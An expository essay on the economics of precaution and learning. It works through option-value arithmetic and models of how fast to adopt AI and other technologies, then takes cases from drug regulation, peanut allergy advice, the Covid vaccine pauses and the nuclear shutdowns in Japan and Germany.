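Suppose a new technology has a 70 percent chance of being good, in which case it brings 10 in each period of use, and a 30 percent chance of being bad, in which case it loses 20. There are two periods, and both count equally. Someone who doesn't know which kind it is can expect a period of full use to bring

(0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 20) = 1

Someone who knows the truth uses the technology only if it is good, so she can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7. Here is what people can expect from five courses of action:

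| What people do | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully, with no way back | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wait, and the truth emerges by itself | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Wait, and the truth doesn't emerge | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Try it at full scale, and stop if it is bad | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Try it at one-tenth scale, with no way back | 0.1 | 6.4 | 6.5 |

Both trials show by the end of the first period whether the technology is bad. The small trial brings 6.4 in the second period rather than 7 because, if the technology is bad, people are stuck with a tenth of it.

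Waiting is better than every option except the reversible trial if the truth emerges by itself, and it is the worst option if it doesn't. More generally, if q is the chance that the truth emerges while people wait, waiting is worth 1 + 6q. It is then better than irreversible adoption when q is above 1/6, but better than the small trial only when q is above 11/12.

The option value in this example is 6, because learning the truth raises the value of waiting from 1 to 7. Waiting is worth only 5 more than irreversible adoption, because people who wait give up the first period's gain. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accused another economist of confusing these two quantities. Option value is never negative, but waiting can still be a mistake. If the technology had only a 5 percent chance of being bad, irreversible adoption would be worth 17 and waiting at most 9.5. Fisher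 and Hanemann quote a statement from the 1974 paper that the irreversibility of an action "does not mean that it should not be undertaken".

Learning also changes how likely a harm must be to justify holding back. Under the earlier formula, B / (B + H), people should reject this technology if the chance that it is bad is above one in three. If adoption is irreversible and they will find out whether it is bad without using it, they should wait whenever that chance is above one in five. But if they can stop at any time and can find out only by using it, a full trial is worthwhile as long as the chance is below one in two. The possible gains and losses per period are the same in all three cases.

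### Learning that needs use

Fisher and Hanemann call learning "dependent" if it requires development and "independent" if it doesn't. An oil company has to drill some exploratory wells to be sure what lies under the seabed off California. This is dependent learning, which strengthens the case for some development. Biologists, however, can study the medicinal plants in a forest without cutting it down. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often more relevant to environmental decisions.

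Waiting may be the better way to learn about forests, where the main uncertainty is about something that already exists. With a new technology, the uncertainty is often about something nobody has used yet. Researchers can test it in a laboratory, but the results are useful only to the extent that the laboratory resembles the world outside.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, studies what happens when the chance of discovering a harm depends on how widely people use the technology. In his model, using it at one-tenth scale gives only a one-in-ten chance of exposing a harm in the first period. This makes a big difference to the two-period example. If people start at a share x of full scale and can't go back, their expected total becomes

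1 + 7x − 6x²

The one-tenth trial is then worth about 1.6, less than the 2 from adopting the technology outright. The best first step is to adopt it at about 58 percent of full scale, which is worth about 3. So a small trial is a good compromise only if it is large enough to reveal the harm.

Gans compares each case with one in which people learn nothing, and asks whether learning should speed up or slow down the first round of adoption:

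| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only use reveals harm | Faster | Slower if the technology looks worth having, but sometimes faster if it doesn't |
| Laboratory work reveals harm | No change | Slower if the technology looks worth having, otherwise no change |

Someone who expects a technology to do more harm than good may still have reason to adopt it sooner, even if she can't go back. Without a trial she would never adopt it, and a limited trial might show that she was wrong.

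Laboratory testing is normal for medicines and building materials, but Gans thinks it works less well where the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change people's behavior once millions use it. His paper is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

### When better knowledge is coming

The two-period example counts gains and losses at face value, and its harm stops when people stop using the technology. Other harms, such as those from asbestos, build up with exposure. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) compares two societies that use the same possibly toxic substance and face the same risk from it. In one, scientists will learn more about the danger before people decide how much to use next. The paper examines whether people in that society should use less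 of it now.

The prospect of better knowledge has two opposite effects on how much of the substance people use now. Because they can adjust their use once they know more, they expect to be better off later and have less reason to hold back today. But they will also react more strongly to what they learn, which makes their future less certain. People often save more when the future is less certain, which economists call prudence, and here saving would mean using less of the substance now.

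Gollier and colleagues find that the prospect of knowledge justifies more caution now only if prudence is more than twice as strong as risk aversion. Economists often describe people's attitude to risk with a single number, γ, which is higher for people who dislike risk more. For someone with consumption x, risk aversion is then γ / x and prudence is (γ + 1) / x. So the condition is

γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1

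Someone who values money at its square root, as in the earlier coin-toss example, has a γ of 0.5. In a simulation with similar preferences, the prospect of better information cut current use of the substance from 10 to 4. With a γ of 2, it made people use more now. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ ranging from 0.1 to 100, so economists can't say which result applies to real societies. (The condition is only about the effect of expecting to learn. People with a high γ may use little of the substance anyway, because they dislike risk.)

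If people can't remove the substance once it has built up, they have a further reason for caution, because using less now keeps more choices open. In the simulation with a γ of 0.5, this reduced current use to below 2. With a γ of 2, the two effects opposed each other, and either could be larger. Precautions can also be irreversible. A company that has paid for pollution controls can't get its money back if the substance turns out to be harmless, and in one model that Gollier and colleagues cite, this made precaution a mistake.

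"We will know more soon" is not a good general argument for restricting something today, but it is much stronger when the harm would last and the restriction would be easy to lift.

### The case for adopting slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy, with AI as its main example. The technology makes output grow faster but may also cause a disaster, after which some of the industries that use it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Industries should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do least damage.

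In their numerical example, the technology starts with a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. By their formula, that chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to 3 percent after 40. They also assume that half the industries using the technology couldn't switch back, and that a disaster would do damage worth between one and five times an industry's output. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, full adoption should take about 40 years.

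If a new technology adds 1.8 percentage points to growth, full adoption should take almost 60 years. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should be adopted more slowly, partly because they assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less by comparison. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

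The long delay depends heavily on how people learn. In this model, society learns about the danger at the same rate however little it uses the technology, so it would learn as much in 40 years without the technology as in 40 years with every industry using it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by saying that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for fraud that researchers can reproduce in an office, but less so for the technology's effects on schools or elections. If those effects appear only at scale, slow adoption also means slow learning. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people something, and leave this to future research.

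Their argument that companies will move too fast doesn't depend on how people learn. A company that bears only part of the harm has too little reason to wait. Companies may also start in the wrong industries. AI-made disinformation, for example, could be profitable for social media platforms but disastrous for democracy. One remedy they suggest is a "regulatory sandbox", which would let low-risk industries use the technology and bar the others from using it until a set date.

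### A speed limit that moves

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning by waiting and learning by doing together. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and both the scaling and the passage of time can reveal whether the technology is good or bad. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly what the firm wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), recommended a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experiments. They now propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the firm can scale up in each period and changes as evidence comes in.

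The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast she would scale up the technology if she ran it herself, using only what she knows. In the two-period example where use is irreversible, she would allow no use at first if she could learn whether the technology was good or bad without a trial. If learning this required a one-tenth trial, she would set the cap at one-tenth. She would then lift the cap if the technology proved good and otherwise keep it at one-tenth.

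Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this policy. The first is that, whatever the firm learns and however much it likes risk, society can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator ran the technology herself. No other policy has a better worst-case guarantee. The hard part is showing that the guarantee still holds when the firm moves more slowly than the cap allows. It does, roughly, because a firm that likes risk more than society does will hold back only for reasons that would also persuade society to hold back.

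The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to her policy. Suppose she announces a tax that she will later want to change. A firm that expects the change may speed up or slow down to influence what she does next. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that offers the best guarantee and that she never has reason to replace. (This theorem also assumes that the technology has a finite number of possible scales.)

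Both results assume that nobody can scale the technology back down. The firm must know at least as much as the regulator, which is realistic for most companies developing a new product. It must also be more willing to take risks than society is, perhaps because it gets more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. The regulator must be able to measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap. Even then, how well the policy works depends on how accurately she estimates the odds. If she is far too pessimistic, it may guarantee only that she does as well as someone who never tries anything.

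Koh and Sanguanmoo say their results still hold if moving slowly also gives people time to develop safeguards. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them, which are the harder questions for proposed limits on AI.

### How peanut advice went wrong

Limits on how fast companies can move don't make people try something they are avoiding. Avoiding peanuts, for example, turned out to be a mistake. British health officials in 1998 and the American Academy of Pediatrics in 2000 advised parents to keep peanuts from children at high risk of allergies until they were three. No trial had tested whether this prevented peanut allergy, but the advice seemed sensible because the allergy can be fatal.

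Parents who followed the advice to keep peanuts from their babies could not discover that it was wrong. If their child became allergic, they had more reason to be glad they had followed it. Doctors who saw more allergic children had more reason to recommend avoidance. Few high-risk babies in these countries ate peanuts regularly, so doctors had hardly any to compare with those who avoided them.

Some of the contrary evidence came from Israel, where babies commonly ate peanut snacks. In 2008, George Du Toit, Gideon Lack and colleagues reported that peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish schoolchildren in Britain as among those in Israel. The American academy withdrew its advice that year because the evidence for it was weak. But the comparison didn't prove that early feeding protected children, since the two countries differ in other ways, and parents still had no clear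 reason to feed babies peanuts.

Du Toit, Lack and colleagues then ran the LEAP trial (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy) and reported it in 2015. They recruited 640 infants between 4 and 11 months old who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both, and excluded those who already reacted strongly to peanut in a skin test. They randomly assigned the infants to eat peanut products regularly or avoid them until age five. At that age, 17.2 percent of the avoidance group were allergic to peanuts, compared with 3.2 percent of the group that ate them. Even among infants who had reacted mildly in the first skin test, early eating cut the rate from 35.3 to 10.6 percent.

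The researchers assigned the diets at random, so this is strong evidence that early feeding prevented many allergies in high-risk infants. It doesn't show that the old advice caused most peanut allergies, since plenty of children became allergic before anyone gave that advice. But the advice was wrong for the children it was supposed to protect. American guidelines began to encourage early feeding in 2015 and went further in 2017.

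In a 2025 study in Pediatrics, Stanislaw Gabryszewski and colleagues used health records from American pediatric practices and found that diagnosed peanut allergy in young children fell from 0.79 percent before the new guidelines to 0.45 percent after the 2017 update. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the guidelines caused the fall. Doctors may have changed how they tested for allergies or recorded them, for example. Still, the LEAP trial would lead us to expect a fall, and early feeding probably explains at least part of it.

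### The cost of lost experiments

The peanut figures give a rough idea of how much harm can come from not running an experiment. The fall from 0.79 to 0.45 percent is 34 fewer diagnoses for every 10,000 children, and about 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year. If the new advice caused the whole fall, and if the practices in the study were typical of the country, each year without that advice meant about 12,000 more children with a peanut allergy. Even if the true number is a quarter of that, it would have been well worth running a trial with 640 infants much earlier.

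A restriction that prevents learning can be wrong for a long time without anyone noticing. If a dangerous product is wrongly allowed, some users get hurt and others can investigate why, but people who wrongly forbid a useful product may never produce the evidence that would change their minds. This argument is stronger than Wildavsky's general praise of trial and error because it applies even to people who would willingly drop a restriction if shown it was mistaken.

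Legal risk can prevent experiments too. Gans cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. Some of the missing implants might have been dangerous, so part of the fall may have been a benefit. The patent count can't show how large that part was, because the missing implants were never invented or tested.

In the two-period example, suppose people could stop using the technology at any time, but a regulator forbids all use until someone proves it safe, which only use could do. On average, society gives up 8 over the first two periods and 7 in each later period of the ban. The regulator could avoid much of this loss by allowing a small, closely supervised trial, as drug regulators do.

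That exemption works only if a small trial does little harm. Suppose a one-tenth trial of a bad technology did all the harm of full use, and nobody could stop it afterwards. If the technology was good, people would gain 1 from the trial and 10 from full use in the next period. If it was bad, they would lose 20 in both periods. The trial would then be worth

(0.7 × 11) − (0.3 × 40) = −4.3

which is worse than never using the technology at all. An outdoor test of mirror bacteria would be a trial of this kind.

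## What delay has cost in medicine

Medicine has the longest record of both kinds of error, although economists can only estimate how many patients a delayed drug would have saved.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviewed an application to sell a sedative called thalidomide. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, according to Pat Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Kelsey thought the company had not tested the drug properly and refused to approve it. Doctors abroad then discovered that it caused severe birth defects when women took it early in pregnancy. According to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, the drug harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, but only an estimated 17 in the United States. West Germany alone had several thousand cases with less than a third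 of America's population, so Kelsey probably spared thousands of American children.

Her precaution proved right within about a year, but only because people in other countries were taking the drug. If every country had waited, the evidence would have had to come from tests on pregnant animals.

Some Americans still received thalidomide despite her refusal, because the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that 1,200 doctors gave it to about 20,000 American patients and had no legal duty to tell them it was experimental.

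In October 1962 President Kennedy signed a law that made companies prove their drugs effective as well as safe, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch*. Companies also had to show the FDA their plans before testing a drug on people, and a drug could no longer go on sale just because the agency hadn't objected within 60 days. Applications had already been getting longer, and they became enormous. Seidman mentions a drug company that submitted 27 pages for one product in 1938 and about 72,000 for an anesthetic in 1968.

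The 1962 law's new controls on drug testing addressed what had gone wrong with thalidomide in America. Critics of the law have mostly attacked its requirement to prove effectiveness, which did not address that problem. Nobody doubted that thalidomide worked as a sedative, and the old law had been enough to keep it off the market.

### Peltzman and the missing drugs

Companies introduced about 42 new chemical compounds a year as medicines in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) blamed the 1962 drug law for the whole fall. He used data from before the law to estimate how the number of new drugs followed demand, measured by factors such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then forecast how many would have appeared after 1962 without the law, and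 attributed the shortfall to it.

The law might still have been worthwhile if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if doctors had been fooled by useless drugs, demand for those drugs would have fallen as doctors learned better. He compared demand for new drugs soon after their launch with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded there had been little waste to prevent. In Seidman's summary, Peltzman estimated that the law saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost $300 million to $400 million in lost drugs and information and another $50 million through weaker competition.

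But steady sales are poor evidence that a drug works. As Seidman points out, doctors generally learn little from experience without large controlled experiments. Many patients would get better without the drug, so a doctor can't easily tell which ones it helped.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas make a different objection in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, that Peltzman's forecast considered only demand. Companies may have already made the easier discoveries. The thalidomide disaster may have made doctors and manufacturers more careful, and better toxicity tests would have raised costs under any law. FDA officials argued that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed, but Grabowski and colleagues found that most academic lists of important drugs showed a decline.

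To separate the law's effect from the other causes, they compared the United States with Britain, which did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Since British companies faced most of the same difficulties but not the American law, the law seems to have roughly doubled the cost of each new drug. Their more careful estimates were that it multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3. British companies also sold drugs in America, so the law may have raised their costs too, in which case these estimates are too low.

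Peltzman was therefore probably right that the law greatly reduced the number of new drugs, but wrong to blame it for the whole fall. We also can't work out from the number of missing drugs how many lives they would have saved. At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one important drug that Americans were missing. It was an unfair test, because nobody can name a drug that a company never developed. But Peltzman did mention practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain but not in America. A few years later its maker withdrew it from general use because it had damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens.

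### Faster reviews and Vioxx

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated what patients gained and lost from the faster reviews. They used drug sales and review times to calculate the economic value of earlier access, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To put an upper limit on the losses, they blamed faster review for all the harm from every drug submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons, and assumed that those drugs had helped nobody. That limit was about 56,000 years of life.

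The count of victims was much too low, so this was not a safe upper limit despite the generous assumptions. One of the withdrawn drugs was Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller on sale from 1999 to 2004, which caused heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues counted 1,349 deaths from it, using reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent to the FDA. Most people who suffer a side effect never report it, and a doctor may have no reason to connect an older patient's heart attack with a painkiller.

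David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues instead compared patients of a large Californian health provider who took Vioxx with others who took similar painkillers. In 2005 they estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44 percent of these people died, as their data suggested, and each lost the 16.2 years that Philipson and colleagues assumed, the lower figure comes to

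88,000 × 0.44 × 16.2 ≈ 627,000 years of life,

which is twice the highest estimate of what faster review gained. Another FDA official dismissed these deaths as the product of a model. They are estimates, but so are the lives saved by earlier access.

A slower FDA might have approved Vioxx too, so the drug's harm doesn't prove that faster review did more harm than good. If the deadlines brought Vioxx to market one year sooner, and the company would have withdrawn it on the same date anyway, then faster review was responsible for roughly a fifth of the harm. That is about 125,000 years of life on the lower figure and 200,000 on the higher, which is close to the estimated gains from all the other drugs. So nobody can say with much confidence whether the deadlines saved lives overall, and the answer depends heavily on Vioxx.

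### A threshold for each disease

An FDA lawyer told Seidman in the 1970s that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukemia. In 2006 the agency approved it for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, under strict controls to prevent pregnancies. The drug was still as dangerous, but these patients had much more to gain from it than people who took it for insomnia.

The usual statistical test for a new drug ignores this difference. It allows a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will pass, whether the disease is deadly or mild. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what the figure should be for each disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) had set out the method in a working paper with the same title:

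1. **Score the harm of rejecting a useful drug.** For each disease, add a year's deaths to the years that patients lived with disability, weighted by how severe it was. Then divide by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, because most men with prostate cancer live with it for a long time.
2. **Score the harm of approving a useless drug.** The same calculation for the side effects of medical treatment in general gives 0.07 per patient.
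3. **Add the harm done by the trial itself.** If the drug is useless, the people who take it in the trial suffer its side effects. If it works, each extra participant delays it for everyone else.
4. **Choose the size of the trial and the pass mark together,** so that the expected harm is as small as possible.

Let N be the number of patients with the disease and n the number of people who take the drug in the trial, with as many again in a comparison group. Let a be the chance that a useless drug passes and b the chance that a useful one fails. Write c₁ for the harm per patient of approving a useless drug and c₂ for the harm of rejecting a useful one. If the drug is as likely to work as not, the expected harm is

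½ × (aN + n) × c₁ + ½ × (b + n / 25,000) × N × c₂

A lower pass mark raises a and reduces b. A larger trial can reduce both, but takes longer. Statisticians express a trial's result as a z-score, which is the treated group's advantage divided by the typical size of chance variation. Useless drugs score zero on average, and 2.5 percent of them score above 1.96. If useful drugs score s on average, the best pass mark is

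s / 2 − ln(c₂ / c₁) / s

When the two errors are equally harmful, the second term is zero and the pass mark lies halfway between the average scores of useless and useful drugs. For pancreatic cancer, c₂ is about ten times c₁, and s is 2.83 in a trial of the best size, so the pass mark falls to about 0.6. For prostate cancer, the pass mark rises to about 2.25.

| Disease | Harm of rejecting a useful drug (c₂) | People taking the drug in the trial | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
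|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

These figures come from the working paper. The published version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. In the working paper, the FDA's customary 2.5 percent threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five.

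The result for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that a drug has an even chance of working, which is generous, since most experimental drugs for this cancer have failed. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if the chance were 60 percent, the best threshold would be 51.2 percent, so a useless drug would be more likely to pass than fail. If the chance were 10 percent, their formulas would give a threshold of about 4 percent.

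They also count the whole burden of the disease as the harm of rejecting a useful drug, as if the drug would have cured everyone. If it would remove only a tenth of the burden, which is more typical of a new cancer drug, the threshold again falls to about 4 percent, even if the drug has a 50 percent chance of working. A threshold of 28 percent is therefore far too high for most of the drugs that companies bring to trial, though the method is a good way to set a threshold and deadlier diseases surely justify more lenient tests.

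### One trial instead of two

For decades the FDA normally wanted two successful trials, which is a much stricter standard than one. A useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing a single trial, so its chance of passing both is 0.025 × 0.025, or one in 1,600.

In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, then its chief medical and scientific officer, announced that one pivotal trial would normally be enough for approval. Under the policy, set out in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), a company needs one well-controlled trial and confirmatory evidence, which can come from animals, similar drugs, a related disease, patient records or knowledge of how the drug works. Former FDA officials criticized how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single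 pivotal trials for most drugs*). The policy was still the standard in December, when Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* discussed how companies should plan for it.

The change is smaller than it sounds, because Congress had allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that from 2017 new drugs most often had a single supporting study. Drugs for cancer and rare diseases had often needed only one trial, so AJMC expects the change to matter more for common diseases.

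Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, and each trial has a 90 percent chance of recognizing a useful one:

| | Useful drugs approved | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Half the drugs work, one trial | 450 | about 13 |
| Half the drugs work, two trials | 405 | fewer than 1 |
| One in ten works, one trial | 90 | about 23 |
| One in ten works, two trials | 81 | fewer than 1 |

If half the drugs tested work, requiring only one trial gives patients 45 more useful drugs but also about a dozen useless ones, which is a worthwhile trade-off for a serious disease. If only one in ten works, patients get nine more useful drugs, and a fifth of all approved drugs are useless. Good confirmatory evidence would improve these figures, but its quality will vary a lot.

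For diabetes, the working paper's best threshold was 1.3 percent. Requiring one trial at 2.5 percent is about twice as lenient, while requiring two is about twenty times as strict, so by this measure the new one-trial standard is closer to the right one. But the calculation leaves out one advantage of a second trial. Unlike a stricter threshold, it can expose mistakes in how researchers ran the first trial, such as a badly chosen comparison group.

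Quicker approval can let in drugs that don't work. In 2022 the FDA approved Relyvrio, a treatment for the fatal nerve disease ALS, based on one trial with 137 participants. Its maker charged about $158,000 a year. In 2024 a trial with 664 participants found no benefit, and the company withdrew the drug. Approving it may still have been a reasonable gamble, because the patients were dying and had few other treatments.

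The FDA also grants "accelerated approval" to drugs that improve a stand-in measure, such as the size of a tumor, if the company promises to test the real benefit later. Ian Liu and colleagues (2024) followed up 46 such approvals for cancer drugs. After more than five years, trials had shown that the drug helped patients live longer or better in 20 cases. The stand-in measure was therefore an unreliable guide to real benefit. Some of the drugs in the other 26 cases may still work, since several trials had not finished and a failed trial can miss a small benefit.

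Removing a drug that doesn't work can take years. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Regular approvals can also rest on weak evidence. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a 2026 study that found that most adult cancer approvals over two decades were regular approvals for wider uses of a drug, and that these too were based on stand-in measures.

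### Pausing the Covid vaccines

Regulators can also pause a product already in use, and the delay can lead to deaths within weeks. In March 2021 Germany, France, Italy, Spain and several other European countries suspended AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine. German officials had found seven cases of a rare blood clot in the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, where they would have expected about one. Most countries resumed using the vaccine within days or weeks, often only for older people. In April the United States paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for ten days after six similar cases in nearly seven million doses.

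The danger was real. The European Medicines Agency concluded in April that there was a possible link with AstraZeneca's vaccine, and 18 of the 86 people whose cases it had reviewed in detail had died. But the risk has to be compared with that of catching Covid unvaccinated. Researchers at Cambridge University's Winton Centre made the comparison for Britain. These are their figures per 100,000 people when few infections were circulating:

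| Age | Intensive-care admissions prevented in 16 weeks | Serious clotting cases caused |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 |

If the benefit is spread evenly over the 16 weeks, a one-week pause for people in their sixties leads to 14.1 / 16, or about 0.9, extra admissions per 100,000. That is more than four times the number of clots the vaccine would ever cause them, and the pause doesn't prevent those clots if people get the same vaccine a week later. For people in their twenties, a one-week pause leads to only 0.05 extra admissions per 100,000, and it prevents 1.1 clotting cases if they then get a different vaccine. So pausing made sense for the young where another vaccine was available, but not for the old.

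Much of Europe also had far more infections in March 2021 than the table assumes. Davide Faranda and colleagues modeled the interruption in France and Italy and found that the interruption would cause many more deaths than the clots would, even on pessimistic assumptions about the vaccine. Denmark was better placed to drop the vaccine permanently, as it did in April, because it had other vaccines and few infections, and had already vaccinated many of its oldest people.

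Defenders of the pauses argued that people would trust vaccines more if they saw officials take side effects seriously. YouGov polls that March gave little support for this in the short run. The share of people who thought the AstraZeneca vaccine safe had fallen since February from 59 to 38 percent in Spain and from 54 to 36 percent in Italy. In Britain, which didn't suspend it, 77 percent still thought it safe. The polls can't show whether the pauses or the news about clots caused the declines, and Britons may have been loyal to a vaccine developed at Oxford. Confidence in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines held up much better, so the pauses don't seem to have turned people against vaccination in general.

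The best evidence for the defenders' view is about honesty, not pausing vaccinations. In experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) found that telling people frankly about a vaccine's drawbacks made them less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Officials can be frank without stopping vaccinations. Britain, for example, published its figures on clots, offered people under 30 a different vaccine, and kept vaccinating everyone else.

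## The risks of what is used instead: nuclear power and driverless cars

People who couldn't get AstraZeneca's vaccine during the pauses either took another one or faced Covid unvaccinated. Most restrictions similarly lead people to use the next-best option, which has its own dangers, or to go without.

Let h be the harm from each unit of the restricted thing, s the harm from each unit of the substitute, and w the harm from each unit that people go without. If they replace a share r of what they used before, the restriction reduces harm only when

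h > r × s + (1 − r) × w

Suppose a power station causes harm of 2 per unit of electricity. After it closes, its customers get 80 percent of their electricity from a dirtier plant, which causes harm of 5 per unit, and go without the other 20 percent, which causes harm of 3 per unit. The harm per unit of the original supply rises from 2 to (0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × 3) = 4.6. An official who counts only the closed station's harm would wrongly conclude that total harm had fallen to zero.

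Japan and Germany shut down nuclear reactors after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Economists have since estimated how many people in Japan died because they used less electricity, and how many in Germany died from the effects of the energy sources that replaced nuclear power.

### Cold homes in Japan

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Within 14 months every reactor in Japan had stopped. Power companies restarted old coal, gas and oil plants, and the share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62 to 88 percent in four years. Imported fuel was expensive, so electricity bills went up.

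*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) examines how the higher electricity bills affected people's health. In each of Japan's ten regions, a single company sold electricity to households at prices the government had to approve. Some regions had relied heavily on reactors and others hardly at all, so bills went up by different amounts and at different times. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose 38 percent in the Tokyo region but only 15 percent in Chugoku, which had got 3 percent of its power from reactors.

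Neidell and his colleagues collected monthly data on prices, electricity spending, weather and deaths in 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. They found that households cut their electricity use a month or two after each price rise, and cut it most in winter. Most Japanese homes outside the north use electricity for heating. Very cold weather killed more people when electricity was expensive.

Neidell and colleagues estimate that higher electricity prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in these cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28 percent of Japan's population, so scaling up gives the paper's national figure of over 4,500. That assumes people elsewhere reacted the same way, which is uncertain because rural Japanese are older but more northerners heat with kerosene. Oil also became more expensive for other reasons. Electricity prices rose 14 percent even in Okinawa, which had no nuclear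 power, so the shutdown didn't cause every death from higher bills. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any deaths from the extra smoke.

An earlier version of the paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), concluded that stopping the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident. This is very likely true if only radiation deaths are counted. The economists cite a projection by John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson of 130 eventual deaths, with a range of 15 to 1,100. But the evacuation was much deadlier than the radiation. Officials in Fukushima prefecture have attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the disaster's indirect effects, such as moving frail people out of hospitals and care homes. Some of these people were fleeing the tsunami rather than the reactors. If most of the deaths are attributed to the accident, the shutdown was deadlier only by the national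 estimate, not by the figure of 1,280 deaths in the cities.

The comparison is also slightly beside the point, since closing other reactors in 2012 could not save anyone from an accident in 2011. The shutdown should be judged by how many future accidents it prevented. If another Fukushima would kill about 2,400 people, the shutdown had to prevent roughly two of them in under four years to save lives overall. It is hard to believe that it did, even in a country with many reactors on earthquake-prone coasts. A short stop to check whether other plants had the same weaknesses would have been much easier to defend, but no reactor restarted for good until August 2015.

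### Coal smoke in Germany

The German government shut almost half of its reactors immediately after Fukushima and planned to close the rest by 2022, though the last three ran until April 2023. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what the closures cost. They used hourly power plant records and machine learning to predict how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had kept running, and compared this with its actual output. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

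Burning coal releases fine particles and gases that cause heart and lung disease. In a 2019 version of their paper, Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year, with over 70 percent of that from deaths. That version estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). Dividing 70 percent of $12 billion by 1,100 gives about $7.6 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value the economists put on a life. The version published in 2022 lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, with deaths from air pollution still accounting for most of it.

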